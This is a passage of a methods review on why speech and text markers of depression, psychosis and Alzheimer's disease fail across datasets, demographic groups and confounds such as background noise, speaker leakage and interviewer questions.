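Depression researchers have more datasets, so they can more easily test a classifier on data it wasn't trained on. Ishikawa and Duke (2026), in *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks*, rebuilt a published text classifier for CMDC, a collection of clinical interviews in Chinese. Their version had an F1 of about 0.95 and an AUROC of about 0.98 on CMDC, with no person in both the training and test data. They then applied it unchanged to other datasets.

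| Dataset | Language | People | Macro-F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA | Chinese | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
| PDCH, cut-off of 8 | Chinese | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, cut-off of 17 | Chinese | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, cut-off of 24 | Chinese | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS | Italian | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the depressed people and one for finding the rest. PDCH appears three times because Ishikawa and Duke tried three cut-offs for depression on its clinician-rated severity scores. E-DAIC is the later version of the DAIC interviews.

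A classifier can perform badly on new data for two reasons. Its marker may no longer be related to depression, in which case depressed people don't score higher than others. Or depressed people may still score higher, but everyone's scores have shifted relative to the cut-off. Suppose that at the original clinic two depressed patients score 0.8 and 0.7, two healthy people score 0.4 and 0.3, and the cut-off is 0.5. If every score is 0.4 lower at a new clinic, the classifier will miss both patients, although they still have the highest scores. F1 for depression drops to 0, while the AUROC remains 1. Reporting both numbers therefore helps show whether the problem is the marker or the cut-off.

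The classifier's cut-off of 0.5 clearly failed here. On E-DAIC, 86 of the 275 people were depressed, and calling everyone depressed would give a macro-F1 of 0.238, exactly what the classifier got. The three PDCH scores match what it would get by calling all 62 people not depressed, if 9, 35 and 50 of them were below the three cut-offs for depression. The MODMA score is also consistent with giving everyone the same label. Ishikawa and Duke don't report how many people the classifier flagged on these datasets, but so many exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. The classifier seems to have scored almost everyone above 0.5 on one dataset and almost everyone below it on another.

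Moving the cut-off might therefore help on MODMA, where the AUROC of 0.672 suggests that depressed people still tended to score higher. But under the bell-curve assumption, even the best cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of only about 0.62, compared with about 0.93 on the original dataset, where the AUROC was 0.98. With 36 people, the 95% confidence interval for the MODMA AUROC also extends down to about 0.5, so the remaining signal may be due to chance.

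With the two stricter definitions of depression, the classifier's AUROCs on PDCH were 0.442 and 0.422, slightly below chance, so the marker itself failed and no change of cut-off would help. The sample is too small to tell whether depressed people really scored lower or the scores were unrelated to depression. A change of language can't explain the failure, since the classifier was trained on Chinese interviews and PDCH is also in Chinese.

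Ishikawa and Duke also tested a published classifier for the Italian dataset that used both speech and text, and had a macro-F1 of 0.955 at home. On the Chinese CMDC interviews, the part that used sound had an AUROC of 0.768, so some of its signal did carry over to a very different language. But the same part was close to guessing on E-DAIC and MODMA, with AUROCs of 0.518 and 0.482. If we had only the CMDC result, we might conclude that vocal signs of depression are much the same everywhere. (The part that used text scored 0.288 on CMDC, well below chance, but it relied on a language model for Italian and could hardly have been expected to understand Chinese.)

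Even on its own dataset, a fairly good marker can have a misleading cut-off. In another experiment, the researchers gave each E-DAIC transcript to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and asked for the probability that the person was depressed. These probabilities ranked people well, with an AUROC of 0.825. But the cut-off that gave the best macro-F1 was around 0.15, so flagging only people with a probability above 0.5 would probably have missed many of the depressed participants.

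The choice of metric can change which classifier looks better. gpt-oss-120b's probability alone gave a macro-F1 of 0.686. When Ishikawa and Duke added it to a classifier trained on the transcripts, macro-F1 rose to 0.723 but the AUROC fell to 0.768. The combined system sorted people into two groups more accurately at the chosen cut-offs but ranked them less accurately.

This distinction also matters to anyone applying an output-only signal from one language model to another. If only the cut-off has moved, they can reset it using examples from the new model where the hidden state is already known. Without such examples, they can see that the scores have shifted, but they can't tell whether high scores still mean the same thing.

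### Rankings on one small test set

Results can mislead even when researchers train and test a classifier on the same dataset. E-DAIC is officially split into 163 people for training, 56 for development and 56 for testing, and most studies report performance on the test set, where each person counts for 1.8%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 75% would score between roughly 64% and 86% on 56 people 95% of the time, so small differences between classifiers could easily be due to chance.

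Ishikawa and Duke built 96 versions of a depression classifier, which differed in whether they used text, sound, video or a combination, and in how they processed these data. They ranked the versions by cross-validation on the 219 people outside the official test, and then by their results on the official test. The best version in cross-validation ranked twentieth on the official test, and the best version on the official test ranked forty-first in cross-validation. No version was in the top three of both rankings.

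They also estimated how much the winner's first place depended on which 56 people were in the test set. They drew 4,000 new test sets of the same size from those 56 people, with repeats allowed. The winner came first in only 32% of them, and its plausible rank ranged from 1 to 19.

The official test still has some value, since the two rankings had a correlation of 0.70 and a version that did very badly on one usually did badly on the other. But picking the best of 96 versions inflates its score, just as picking the best of many features does. The same can happen across a field when many teams test on the same 56 people and publish only their best result.

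### Replication and the AMP SCZ programme

Research on predicting mental illness from speech has hardly any independent replications. For *Speech and Language Markers as Longitudinal Predictors of Youth Mental Health* (2025), Sellier Silva, Ahrens and colleagues searched for studies that recorded young people's speech and then followed them to see who became ill or got worse. They found 11, including five on psychosis and three on depression. No two independent studies used the same protocol or variables, so the reviewers concluded that the field has no replicable findings to date. Only Corcoran's study tested its predictor on a separate sample.

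The review calls Corcoran's result a replication of Bedi's in one place, but the two studies used different speaking tasks and coherence measures, and most of the other features differed too. Some results contradict each other. Speech with little content predicted psychosis up to eight years ahead in one study but did not predict it significantly in another with a much shorter follow-up.

Sellier Silva and colleagues rated the quality of each study out of 8, and only Bedi's got full marks, although they also criticise it for testing its classifier on the same people it was trained on. The scale they used covers matters such as recruitment, follow-up and how researchers established who was ill, so a study can score well and still report an accuracy that means very little.

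The Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia programme (AMP SCZ) could provide a much better test. It has 43 sites in North and South America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Its planned size is 2,040 people at high risk of psychosis and 652 controls from the community (Addington, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Baseline Clinical Characterization of Participants in the Accelerating Medicines Partnership Schizophrenia Program*). Participants are 12 to 30 years old, and the programme follows them for two years (*Enabling FAIR data stewardship in complex international multi-site studies*, 2025). It also collects speech recordings, brain scans, blood samples and cognitive test results from them.

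This design addresses several problems with earlier studies. In the Singapore cohort from which Tan's team drew its recordings, about 10% of high-risk people became psychotic. At that rate, AMP SCZ would have around 200 cases, compared with 24 in Corcoran's two cohorts combined. Researchers could train a predictor on data from some sites and test it unchanged at others. The programme excludes anyone who is taking antipsychotics at the first assessment or has taken more than a small amount in the past, so those drugs are unlikely to explain differences in speech at that point.

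Addington and colleagues had initial data on 1,642 high-risk people and 519 controls, but they analysed only clinical measures such as symptoms, depression and everyday functioning. A PubMed search in December 2026 found no results from the programme on whether speech predicts psychosis.

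## Psychiatric markers tested across race, gender and other groups

Even within one country and one language, a marker can work for some people and not for others, and a single accuracy figure for the whole sample won't show this. The clearest example is the use of "I", "me" and "my", which researchers had regarded as weakly but dependably linked to depression. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection* says that Edwards and Holtzman's meta-analysis had suggested the link was equally present across ages, genders and kinds of text. Hardly anyone had checked whether it depended on race.

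### Pronouns and depression in Black and White Facebook users

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) reports on 868 English speakers in the United States, half of them Black and half White, who filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and shared their Facebook status updates. The two groups had similar ages and proportions of women. Overall, people with higher depression scores used "I" words more, as expected. But the link came entirely from the White participants, since Black participants used "I" about equally often at every level of depression.

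Rai and colleagues found that the use of "I" varied by a similar amount in both groups. The result therefore can't be explained by Black participants all using "I" at nearly the same rate, which would have left no variation for depression to explain. Black participants also used "I" more on average.

The researchers then looked at 23 topics (groups of words that tend to occur together) that expressed negative emotion and were related to depression in the whole sample. Use of five of them, including self-criticism and worthlessness, rose with depression only among White participants. For the other 18, the relationship with depression didn't differ significantly by race.

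Finally, the team trained one model on each group, with similar amounts of text, to predict depression scores. They tested both models on people left out of training. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

| Training group | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants | 0.392 | 0.132 |
| Black participants | 0.204 | 0.126 |

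The last figure, 0.126, matters most because it suggests that having too few Black participants in the training data, the usual explanation when a classifier does badly on a minority, is not the whole explanation here. If it were, a model trained only on Black participants should have predicted their scores about as well as the White-trained model predicted White participants' scores, but it did no better than the model trained without any Black participants. Based on the squared correlations, the predictions accounted for about 15% of the variation in White participants' scores and less than 2% in Black participants' scores. A second pair of models, which used BERT instead of word counts and topics, gave the same pattern, with correlations of 0.347 for White participants and 0.058 for Black participants when each model was trained and tested on the same group.

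With 434 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for 0.126 runs from about 0.03 to 0.22, well below the interval for 0.392, which runs from 0.31 to 0.47, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The finding that the model trained on Black participants worked better on White ones could easily be chance. More data might also help, because 434 people may be too few if Black users express depression in more varied ways, but the experiment shows that equal representation is not enough.

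Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black users' language, or that it may show in features they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. They matched users on age and gender but didn't control for income, education or habits on Facebook, so their design doesn't rule out other variables as explanations, although they say it does. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features*, published in 2026, still describes the evidence for the racial difference as emerging.

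### How a group difference breaks a marker

A group can have a different average level of the marker, so that everyone in it scores higher or lower. It can have a different slope, meaning that the marker changes more, less or not at all as the hidden state gets worse. The questionnaire or diagnosis that researchers treat as the truth can also mean something different in that group.

Different levels and different slopes are easy to confuse. For example, a researcher might count "I" words per 100 words for four people in each of three groups, and choose a cut-off of 6 because it works perfectly in group A.

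| Group | Not depressed | Depressed | Balanced accuracy with a cut-off of 6 | Best possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 5 | 7 and 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B (higher level) | 7 and 8 | 10 and 11 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C (higher level, flat slope) | 7 and 9 | 7 and 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The cut-off flags everyone in groups B and C, so the two failures look the same. Raising the cut-off to 9 fixes the problem in group B. In group C, raising it to 8 flags one depressed person and one healthy person, and no other cut-off does better than guessing. Rai's Black participants resemble group C, with a higher average and a flat slope. A researcher who noticed only the higher average could adjust for it and wrongly conclude that the marker now worked.

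A reversed slope, like the one for coherence in Danish, is less hopeless than a flat one, because a model trained on that group could still use the signal. With a flat slope, the only remedy is a different marker. Even separate cut-offs have a cost, since whoever applies them has to know which group each new person belongs to. (For a language model, the new group might be another model or a later version.)

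A difference in what the questionnaire measures is harder to spot, because the marker and the questionnaire may both look normal. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* found no significant differences of this kind between racial groups in a multiracial American sample. This makes the questionnaire a less likely explanation for Rai's result, though the two studies had different participants. But age mattered for the ninth item, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. Its loading, which is how strongly an item tracks overall depression, was 0.90 in Generation Z and only 0.36 in baby boomers. A marker that picked up suicidal language might therefore track depression scores well in young adults and poorly in baby boomers.

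A bigger problem is that diagnosis rates differ by race. *Meta-analysis of Black vs. White racial disparity in schizophrenia diagnosis* (Olbert, Nagendra and Buck, 2018) pooled American studies. According to the summary in *The weaponization of medicine*, Black people were about 2.4 times as likely as White people to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, and structured interviews did not significantly narrow the gap.

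Researchers disagree about why Black patients are diagnosed with schizophrenia more often. Some think clinicians mistake mood disorders or the effects of trauma for schizophrenia in these patients, as *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* reports. But psychiatrist Mark Olfson told Psychiatric Times (2026) that a nationally representative survey, in which clinicians used structured interviews, also found more schizophrenia-spectrum disorders among Black adults. Misdiagnosis is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference.

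If some Black patients in a speech classifier's training data were misdiagnosed, their labels are wrong. Comparing the classifier's accuracy by race would not reveal the problem, because predictions that match those wrong labels count as correct.

### Depression classifiers by race and gender

Three years before Rai's study, *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) found that depression classifiers performed unevenly across gender and racial groups on Twitter. It used two datasets, CLPsych (950 users) and Multitask (2,800 users, including some from CLPsych). Half the users in each had said publicly that they had a diagnosis of depression. The datasets had so few Asian, Black and Hispanic users that the researchers combined them into one category, people of colour. The table gives the F1 score for each group. The last column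 gives the scores when the classifier was trained on equal numbers from each group.

| Group | CLPsych | Multitask | Multitask with equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Men of colour | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that the classifiers do worse on people of colour in general, but women of colour had by far the lowest score in one dataset and the highest in the other. This suggests that the scores depend heavily on which few people happened to be included. The published confidence intervals are very narrow, mostly within 0.02, but they come from retraining the classifier on 100 resampled training sets, so they don't reflect how much the scores would change with different test users.

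Balancing the groups raised the score for men of colour by only 0.03 and lowered the other groups' scores by between 0.09 and 0.15, so the gap narrowed mostly because the classifier got worse for everyone else. In CLPsych, errors also remained more common for people of colour when each group contributed the same amount of data, which agrees with Rai's finding that representation isn't the only problem.

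The pronoun marker was also unreliable. In CLPsych, depressed users of colour did not differ from other users of colour in how often they used first-person pronouns, and in Multitask the same was true of men of colour. This count included "we", which Rai and colleagues found was more common among less depressed people. The classifier still scored 0.76 for men of colour in CLPsych, so it must have used other signs in their tweets.

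An important weakness is that Aguirre and colleagues inferred these users' race and gender from the words in their tweets instead of asking them. The software they used was right about 82% of the time for race and 83% for gender, and they kept only users classified with very high confidence. This may have selected people who write in stereotypical ways. When the researchers used other methods, such as inferring race from names, the trends were broadly similar but the gaps were smaller.

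Newer language models don't necessarily fail on the same groups. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, compared two models on the 189-interview version of DAIC. They trained Mental-RoBERTa, a small language model, further on the interviews, and put a few example interviews in the prompt of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI chat model.

Mental-RoBERTa had a balanced accuracy of 0.75 for White participants, 0.71 for African Americans and 0.50, no better than guessing, for Hispanic participants. GPT-4o-mini, given one example interview, scored 0.66, 0.84 and 0.69 for the same three groups. White participants thus had the highest accuracy with Mental-RoBERTa but the lowest with GPT-4o-mini.

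These differences are based on very few people. The dataset has 21 depressed White participants, 9 depressed African Americans and 3 depressed Hispanic participants. Correctly identifying one more of the 3 depressed Hispanic participants would raise that group's balanced accuracy by 0.17. The African American result is still a useful counterexample to the idea that text can't reveal depression in Black people, though these participants were answering an interviewer, which is very different from posting on Facebook.

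The choice of fairness measure also affects the conclusion about gender. Junias and colleagues report less gender bias in GPT-4o-mini than in Mental-RoBERTa, because its detection rates for depressed women and depressed men differed by 7 percentage points, half the gap for Mental-RoBERTa. This measure ignores false alarms. Calculated from their figures, GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about 36% of men and 23% of women without depression, compared with about 5% and 8% for Mental-RoBERTa. The gap in balanced accuracy between men and women was also larger for GPT-4o-mini (0.10) than for Mental-RoBERTa (0.06).

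Junias and colleagues also told GPT-4o-mini to treat people equally regardless of race, gender and other characteristics, but this did not consistently narrow the racial gaps.

### Psychosis markers across groups and over time

Schizophrenia research has less evidence on group differences, and it comes from smaller studies. *Automated measures of speech content and speech organization in schizophrenia* (Minor, Lundin and colleagues, 2023) calculated speech measures for people who told stories about their lives on two occasions. The repeat recordings were made after six months for 101 people and after a year for 47. Several measures varied with race, income and education.

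Groups that differ in this way may differ only in their average scores, and a new cut-off could correct for that. To find out whether the relationship between scores and symptoms (the slope) differs too, researchers have to compare it within each group. One study did something similar with video "selfies" by 35 patients with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. According to the review *Natural Language Processing and Schizophrenia*, the study's language-based measure of paranoia was more valid for women and for White patients, but 35 people are too few to establish this.

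Minor and colleagues also measured test–retest reliability, which is how closely a person's scores agree on two occasions, here six months apart. It was fair for measures of what people talked about and fair to good for measures of how they organised it. Imperfect reliability weakens a marker's observed correlations. If a marker's reliability is 0.5 and its true correlation with symptoms is 0.4, a study will observe a correlation of about 0.28 on average, even if it measures symptoms perfectly. But some of the change over six months may reflect real changes in symptoms, which a good marker should track.

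The most encouraging evidence comes from *Automated speech and language markers of longitudinal changes in psychosis symptoms* (Tang, Spilka and colleagues, 2025), which reports that the relationships between speech and symptoms were largely robust to gender and race. The researchers recorded 66 people with psychotic disorders soon after admission to a New York hospital and tried to record them again at discharge and three and six months later. They combined 357 speech features into a single score and tested whether its relationship with symptoms differed between groups.

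The relationship did not differ significantly by gender. It did differ by race for negative symptoms and for positive symptoms (such as hallucinations and delusions), mainly between White participants and everyone else. It did not differ significantly by race for thought disorder, meaning disorganised thinking and speech.

The study was too small for its negative results to be very reassuring. It began with 16 White participants and 15 women, and by six months only 3 White participants and 2 women remained. If the true correlations in two groups were 0.392 and 0.126, as different as those in Rai's study, comparing 16 people with 49 at a single session would detect that difference only about 15% of the time. Repeated recordings help somewhat, but the study could still have missed large differences. The racial differences it found are also uncertain, because they depend on so few White participants.

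Tang's results on the stage of illness are more informative because they follow the same people over time. At admission, each one-standard-deviation rise in the combined speech score was associated with about 5.9 more points on the thought disorder scale. By our calculation from the fitted model, this slope fell to 3.8 at discharge, 1.7 at three months and −0.4 at six months. For positive symptoms, the relationship changed direction after discharge. A clinic that learned to interpret the score from inpatients could therefore misread it after they were discharged.

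The later figures are rough because only 22 people returned at three months and 18 at six, and the model forced the slope to change by the same amount between sessions. Individual features were often more stable than the combined score. Of the 15 that Tang and colleagues linked to thought disorder, 12 had the same relationship with it throughout. One of these was the frequency of subordinating conjunctions such as "because" and "although", which people with more severe thought disorder used more often both in hospital and after discharge.

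## Tests that look for confounds in speech and text datasets

When a marker fails at a new site or in a new group, researchers often can't tell why. They can look for the cause in the original dataset by removing the part that is supposed to carry the signal and checking whether the classifier still works. If it does, at least some of its accuracy probably comes from a confound. Most of these tests are easy to run, and anyone with the data can repeat them.

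### Removing the speech

The most striking result comes from research on Alzheimer's disease. The Pitt corpus, the largest public collection of recordings for this research, contains elderly people with and without the disease describing a drawing of a kitchen scene. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, cut out the silent parts of each recording, joined them together and trained a classifier on them. It separated patients from healthy people with 98.9% accuracy, slightly better than the 97.2% it reached with the full recordings. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.)

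The likely explanation is that background noise differed between the patients' recordings and the controls'. When the researchers trained a classifier on the participants' voices and applied it to the interviewers' voices, it correctly identified whether the interviewee was a patient 83.1% of the time. After they removed steady noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell to 63.1% for silence and 82% for full recordings. There were about 168 patients and 99 controls, with one recording each, so calling everyone a patient would have been right about 63% of the time. The cleaned silence therefore contained little or no usable information about who was ill.

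Cleaning a dataset doesn't always remove its confounds. Gauder, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets*, tested ADReSSo, a part of the Pitt corpus that competition organisers had already cleaned. Classifiers given only the parts of the recordings without speech still had an average AUROC of up to 0.66, and up to 0.75 on a small dataset of Spanish speakers from Chile.

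File formats could explain much of this. In the Chilean dataset, 16 of the 21 patients but only 2 of the 18 controls had recordings with the lowest sampling rate. By our calculation from the published counts, ranking people by sampling rate alone, from lowest to highest, would also give an AUROC of about 0.75. Gauder and colleagues converted all the files to the same rate, but other traces of the recording equipment probably remained. In ADReSSo, 16 of the 77 controls and none of the patients had files with a constant bit rate. Detecting that difference alone would give an AUROC of about 0.60.

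A dataset can pass the silence test and still have a confound, such as an echo, which is hard to detect when nobody is speaking. Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, found that a measure of reverberation differed significantly between patients and controls in ADReSSo's training recordings, but they could not recover that measure from the parts without speech.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, applied the silence test to five more datasets and report that silence frequently matched or beat full audio. One of the five was E-DAIC, the 275-interview depression dataset. Depending on which acoustic features they used, silence gave a weighted F1 (the average of the two groups' F1 scores, weighted by group size) of between 0.66 and 0.74. But 209 of the 275 people had the label "not depressed", and giving everyone that label would score about 0.66. (Ishikawa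 and Duke's version of the labels has more depressed people, 86 instead of 66.)

With only about 55 people in the test group, 0.74 isn't clearly better than 0.66, so the result doesn't show that depression can be detected from silence. Full interviews did no better, at 0.66 to 0.75, so the classifier may not have detected depression from speech either. With all three sets of features, the first second of each recording also gave the same score as the full interview, to two decimal places. Most of these one-second clips contain no speech, so the match may be due to a processing error.

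The other four datasets gave mixed results. One contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted where each recording was made instead of a diagnosis. The F1 on silence was as high as 0.89, which shows that a classifier can recognise a recording location but not that location is confounded with any diagnosis. For dysarthria, a speech disorder, scores were higher on silence than on full audio, but the dataset has 15 speakers, so the test group had about three. In one Parkinson's dataset, scores were 0.65 to 0.71 on silence and 0.69 to 0.75 on full audio, even though everyone was reportedly recorded in the same conditions. In another, they were 0.46 to 0.59 on silence and 0.74 to 0.87 on full audio, as we would expect if the classifier depended on speech.

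Even when silence predicts the diagnosis, a classifier might not use the background when speech is also available. Kopar and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the ADReSSo recordings and counting how often a trained classifier's diagnosis changed. Noise changed up to 51% of the diagnoses, compared with 8% for reverberation in the same setup. About half the participants were patients, so roughly 51% of diagnoses would change if the noise made the classifier give everyone the same diagnosis.

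Background noise levels in the original recordings did not differ significantly between patients and controls, so comparing them would not have revealed this weakness. The experiment shows that noise can change the classifier's answers, but not that the original accuracy came from noise.

### Testing on new speakers

Leakage occurs when material from the same person or source appears in both the training and test data. Researchers can easily cause it by accident, because they often cut each interview into many short segments and then assign the segments to the two sets at random.

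Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, used the 189-interview version of DAIC to measure the effect of having the same speakers in the training and test sets. They set aside 38 people and used half of each person's segments, 714 in total, as the test set. The first training set had 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. For the second, they replaced 714 of those segments with the unused half of the test speakers' segments. This kept the two training sets the same size, and 86% of the second set's segments still came from the original 151 people.

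A classifier trained on the second set was 97.65% accurate, but the same kind of classifier trained on the first set was only 58.74% accurate. Around 70% of the people in the dataset are not depressed, so labeling everyone as not depressed would probably have been more accurate than the classifier trained on the first set. The best of the 12 versions that Yeh and colleagues tried reached 70.31% on new speakers, about the same as labeling everyone as not depressed.

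Each participant gave one interview and has one label, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising a voice from the training data. The classifier with 97.65% accuracy retained enough information to identify the speaker, out of 38 people, 91% of the time. The four versions built on another speech model could identify the speaker only 5% to 10% of the time, and their accuracy was 55% to 67% even when the test speakers were in the training data.

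Yeh and colleagues compare the overlapping setup to a patient returning to a clinic that already has their recordings. But both halves of each person's speech came from one interview, with the same mood, room and microphone. A real patient might have recovered since the last visit, and a classifier that had learned their voice would still give the old diagnosis.

It is hard to tell how many published results have this problem. Ishikawa and Duke cite a review of 66 studies that found leakage in at least six. Another 16 did not describe their methods well enough for the reviewers to check.

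Leakage can inflate accuracy even when a speaker's identity doesn't reveal the answer, as in emotion-recognition datasets, where the same actor performs many emotions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) re-examined classifiers with published accuracies of 91% to 94% on three such datasets. The original researchers had made altered copies of the recordings before splitting them at random, so versions of one recording could end up in both the training and test sets. On new speakers, accuracy was 26% to 54%. The lowest figure came from a dataset with only four speakers, which gives a classifier too few voices to learn from, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

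### Using only the interviewer's questions

If a classifier has learned how depressed people talk, it should fail when it sees only the interviewer's side of the conversation. *DAIC-WOZ* (Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the 189-interview version of DAIC, in which a hidden human operator chooses what the animated interviewer, Ellie, says from a fixed list of 191 utterances. A classifier trained only on Ellie's words had a macro-F1 of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for one trained only on the participants' words.

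The operator's choices depended on what participants said. If someone answered yes to "have you been diagnosed with depression", Ellie asked follow-up questions such as "how long ago were you diagnosed" and "do you still go to therapy now". The classifier relied on these follow-ups rather than the question about diagnosis, which Ellie could ask anyone. Ellie's words therefore indirectly record the participants' answers, mostly in the second half of the interview, where the questions become more personal. Another classifier of Ellie's words scored 0.84 using only the second half and 0.60 using only the first.

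Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the test on more data, including the Italian dataset ANDROIDS. They used Longformer, a language model for long texts, and a graph network that relies mostly on keywords. The table shows macro-F1 scores.

| Data | Model | Participant's words only | Interviewer's words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDROIDS | Longformer | 0.79 | 0.98 |
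| ANDROIDS | Graph network | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| DAIC, 35 development interviews | Longformer | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| DAIC, 35 development interviews | Graph network | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| DAIC, 47 test interviews | Longformer | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DAIC, 47 test interviews | Graph network | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The DAIC result is weaker on the test interviews. Watawana and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its score on the 35 development interviews, which inflates those scores. On the 47 test interviews, the graph network scored about 0.26 lower, whether it used Ellie's questions or the participants' answers, and Longformer did better with the answers than with the questions. Ellie's questions are still informative, but the claim that they are more informative than the answers depends on a small set of interviews and on the model.

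The result for ANDROIDS is more worrying because its interviewers were told to say as little as possible. The graph network concentrated on questions about family, work and the past week. The interviewers may have asked patients and controls different things, which could easily happen if they knew who was a patient. Transcription errors could also have contributed, since software produced all the transcripts. An E-DAIC transcript made the same way has the interviewer saying "Thanks for watching!" mid-interview, which is probably such an error.

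Researchers who work with written text use a similar test. In one common task, a program decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, points out that classifiers shown only the second sentence did much better than chance. Someone testing a lie detector for language models could likewise give it only the prompts. If it still detects the lies, it may be relying on how the researchers asked for them.

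### Using only the identity of the dataset

Researchers often combine small datasets to get enough participants. If depression is more common in one dataset than another, a classifier can do well just by recognising which dataset a recording came from.

For example, suppose dataset A has 100 people, 50 of them depressed, and dataset B has 100 people, 10 of them depressed. Without analysing anyone's speech, a program gives everyone in A a score of 0.5 and everyone in B 0.1. There are 60 depressed people and 140 others, which makes 8,400 pairs of one depressed and one non-depressed person. The depressed person has the higher score in 4,500 pairs (50 from A with 90 from B), and the two people tie in 3,400 pairs. If each tie counts as half, the AUROC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400, or 0.74.

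Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, give the general formula:

AUROC from dataset identity = (W + T/2) / (P × N)

*P* is the total number of depressed people and *N* is the total number of others. *W* is the number of pairs in which the depressed person comes from the dataset with the higher rate of depression, and *T* is the number of pairs in which both people come from the same dataset or from datasets with the same rate. Anyone can calculate the result from a table of participant numbers.

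Polak and colleagues combined five depression datasets in English, Italian and Chinese, with 590 people in total. The share of people who were depressed ranged from 11% to 52% across the datasets, so predicting depression from dataset identity alone gives an AUROC of 0.697. A simple classifier could identify a person's dataset from the sound at least 97.5% of the time.

The researchers then tried to detect depression using six ways of turning speech into numbers. When they trained and tested on all five datasets together, with new speakers in the test, the AUROCs ranged from 0.629 to 0.725. Five of the six were below 0.697, the AUROC that dataset identity alone would give. When they left one dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUROCs were between 0.434 and 0.475, no better than guessing. Testing on new speakers is therefore not enough if they come from the same datasets as the training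 speakers.

To see how much the different depression rates mattered, Polak and colleagues removed people until about 19% of those in each dataset were depressed. For one of the speech models, this shrank the gap between the two kinds of test from 0.206 to 0.023. Removing a similar number of people without changing the rates left the gap at 0.209. But a second experiment suggests a smaller effect. When the researchers shuffled the depression labels within each dataset, so the classifiers could learn only from differences between datasets, the average gap was 0.060. Dataset identity clearly helped the classifiers, but we don't know exactly how much.

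The problem is worst when patients and controls come from different sources. *Is It PTSD or the Production?* (2026) describes this problem in the standard dataset for detecting post-traumatic stress disorder from video. Most of the patients appear in news clips or testimonials by military veterans, and most of the controls appear in professionally produced celebrity interviews. A classifier could separate the two groups by the lighting or the topic. The most recent system the paper describes was 77.78% accurate, but without further tests we can't tell how much of that accuracy is related to the disorder.

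### Comparing with word count

The simplest explanation for a difference in language between two groups is often that one group says less. Stein, Bobrovskiy and colleagues (2026) tested how often complex measures improve on simply measuring how much people say. In *Cross-linguistic benchmarking of NLP metrics for psychosis research*, they compared 51 common measures of speech in psychosis, including word count and sentence length, using recordings of 59 patients and 20 healthy controls who spoke German, and 31 patients and 30 controls who spoke Russian.

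Few measures correlated more strongly with symptom severity than the best measure of quantity did. Among the German-speaking patients, average sentence length had a correlation of −0.28 with overall severity, so sicker patients tended to speak in shorter sentences. Some measures had slightly stronger correlations, including several versions of coherence and the size of a network made from the words each person used (about −0.31). In Russian, word count had a correlation of −0.35, and no other measure had a stronger one.

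The results were similar for telling patients from healthy people. In German, only maximum sentence length and the spread of sentence lengths beat average sentence length, and both also depend on how much people say. In Russian, no measure beat word count. Adding any single measure to a model that already included the best measure of quantity, along with age, sex and education, explained less than 10% more of the variation in symptoms. The true gain may be smaller, because samples this small tend to exaggerate it.

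Many of the complex measures also depend partly on length. A person who says more uses more different words, which makes their word network larger. Iter and colleagues found that longer sentences raise coherence scores. Length can make a measure of a language model's uncertainty look better than it is, too. Comparing a new measure with a simple word count is therefore a useful test in both fields.

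However, word count differs somewhat from confounds such as background noise, because saying very little can be a symptom of psychosis. It can also be a symptom of other conditions. The Russian study included 18 people with mood disorders, mainly with depressive symptoms. They said an average of 96 words per task, compared with 93 for the patients with psychosis and 184 for the healthy controls. Word count therefore separated both groups of patients from the controls about equally well (*d* of about 1.1 by our calculation), but it hardly separated the two groups of patients from each other.

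Stein and colleagues found the same pattern across the other measures. They calculated how strongly each measure separated people with psychosis from healthy people, then did the same for depression. The correlation between the two sets of results was 0.85. Most of the strongest measures therefore seem to detect being unwell rather than psychosis specifically.

The 0.85 figure is probably somewhat inflated, because both comparisons used the same 30 controls. If those controls happened to be unusually talkative, both patient groups would seem quiet by comparison. The controls also had two to three more years of education than either patient group, which could affect how much they said. But neither problem would help a measure distinguish psychosis from depression.

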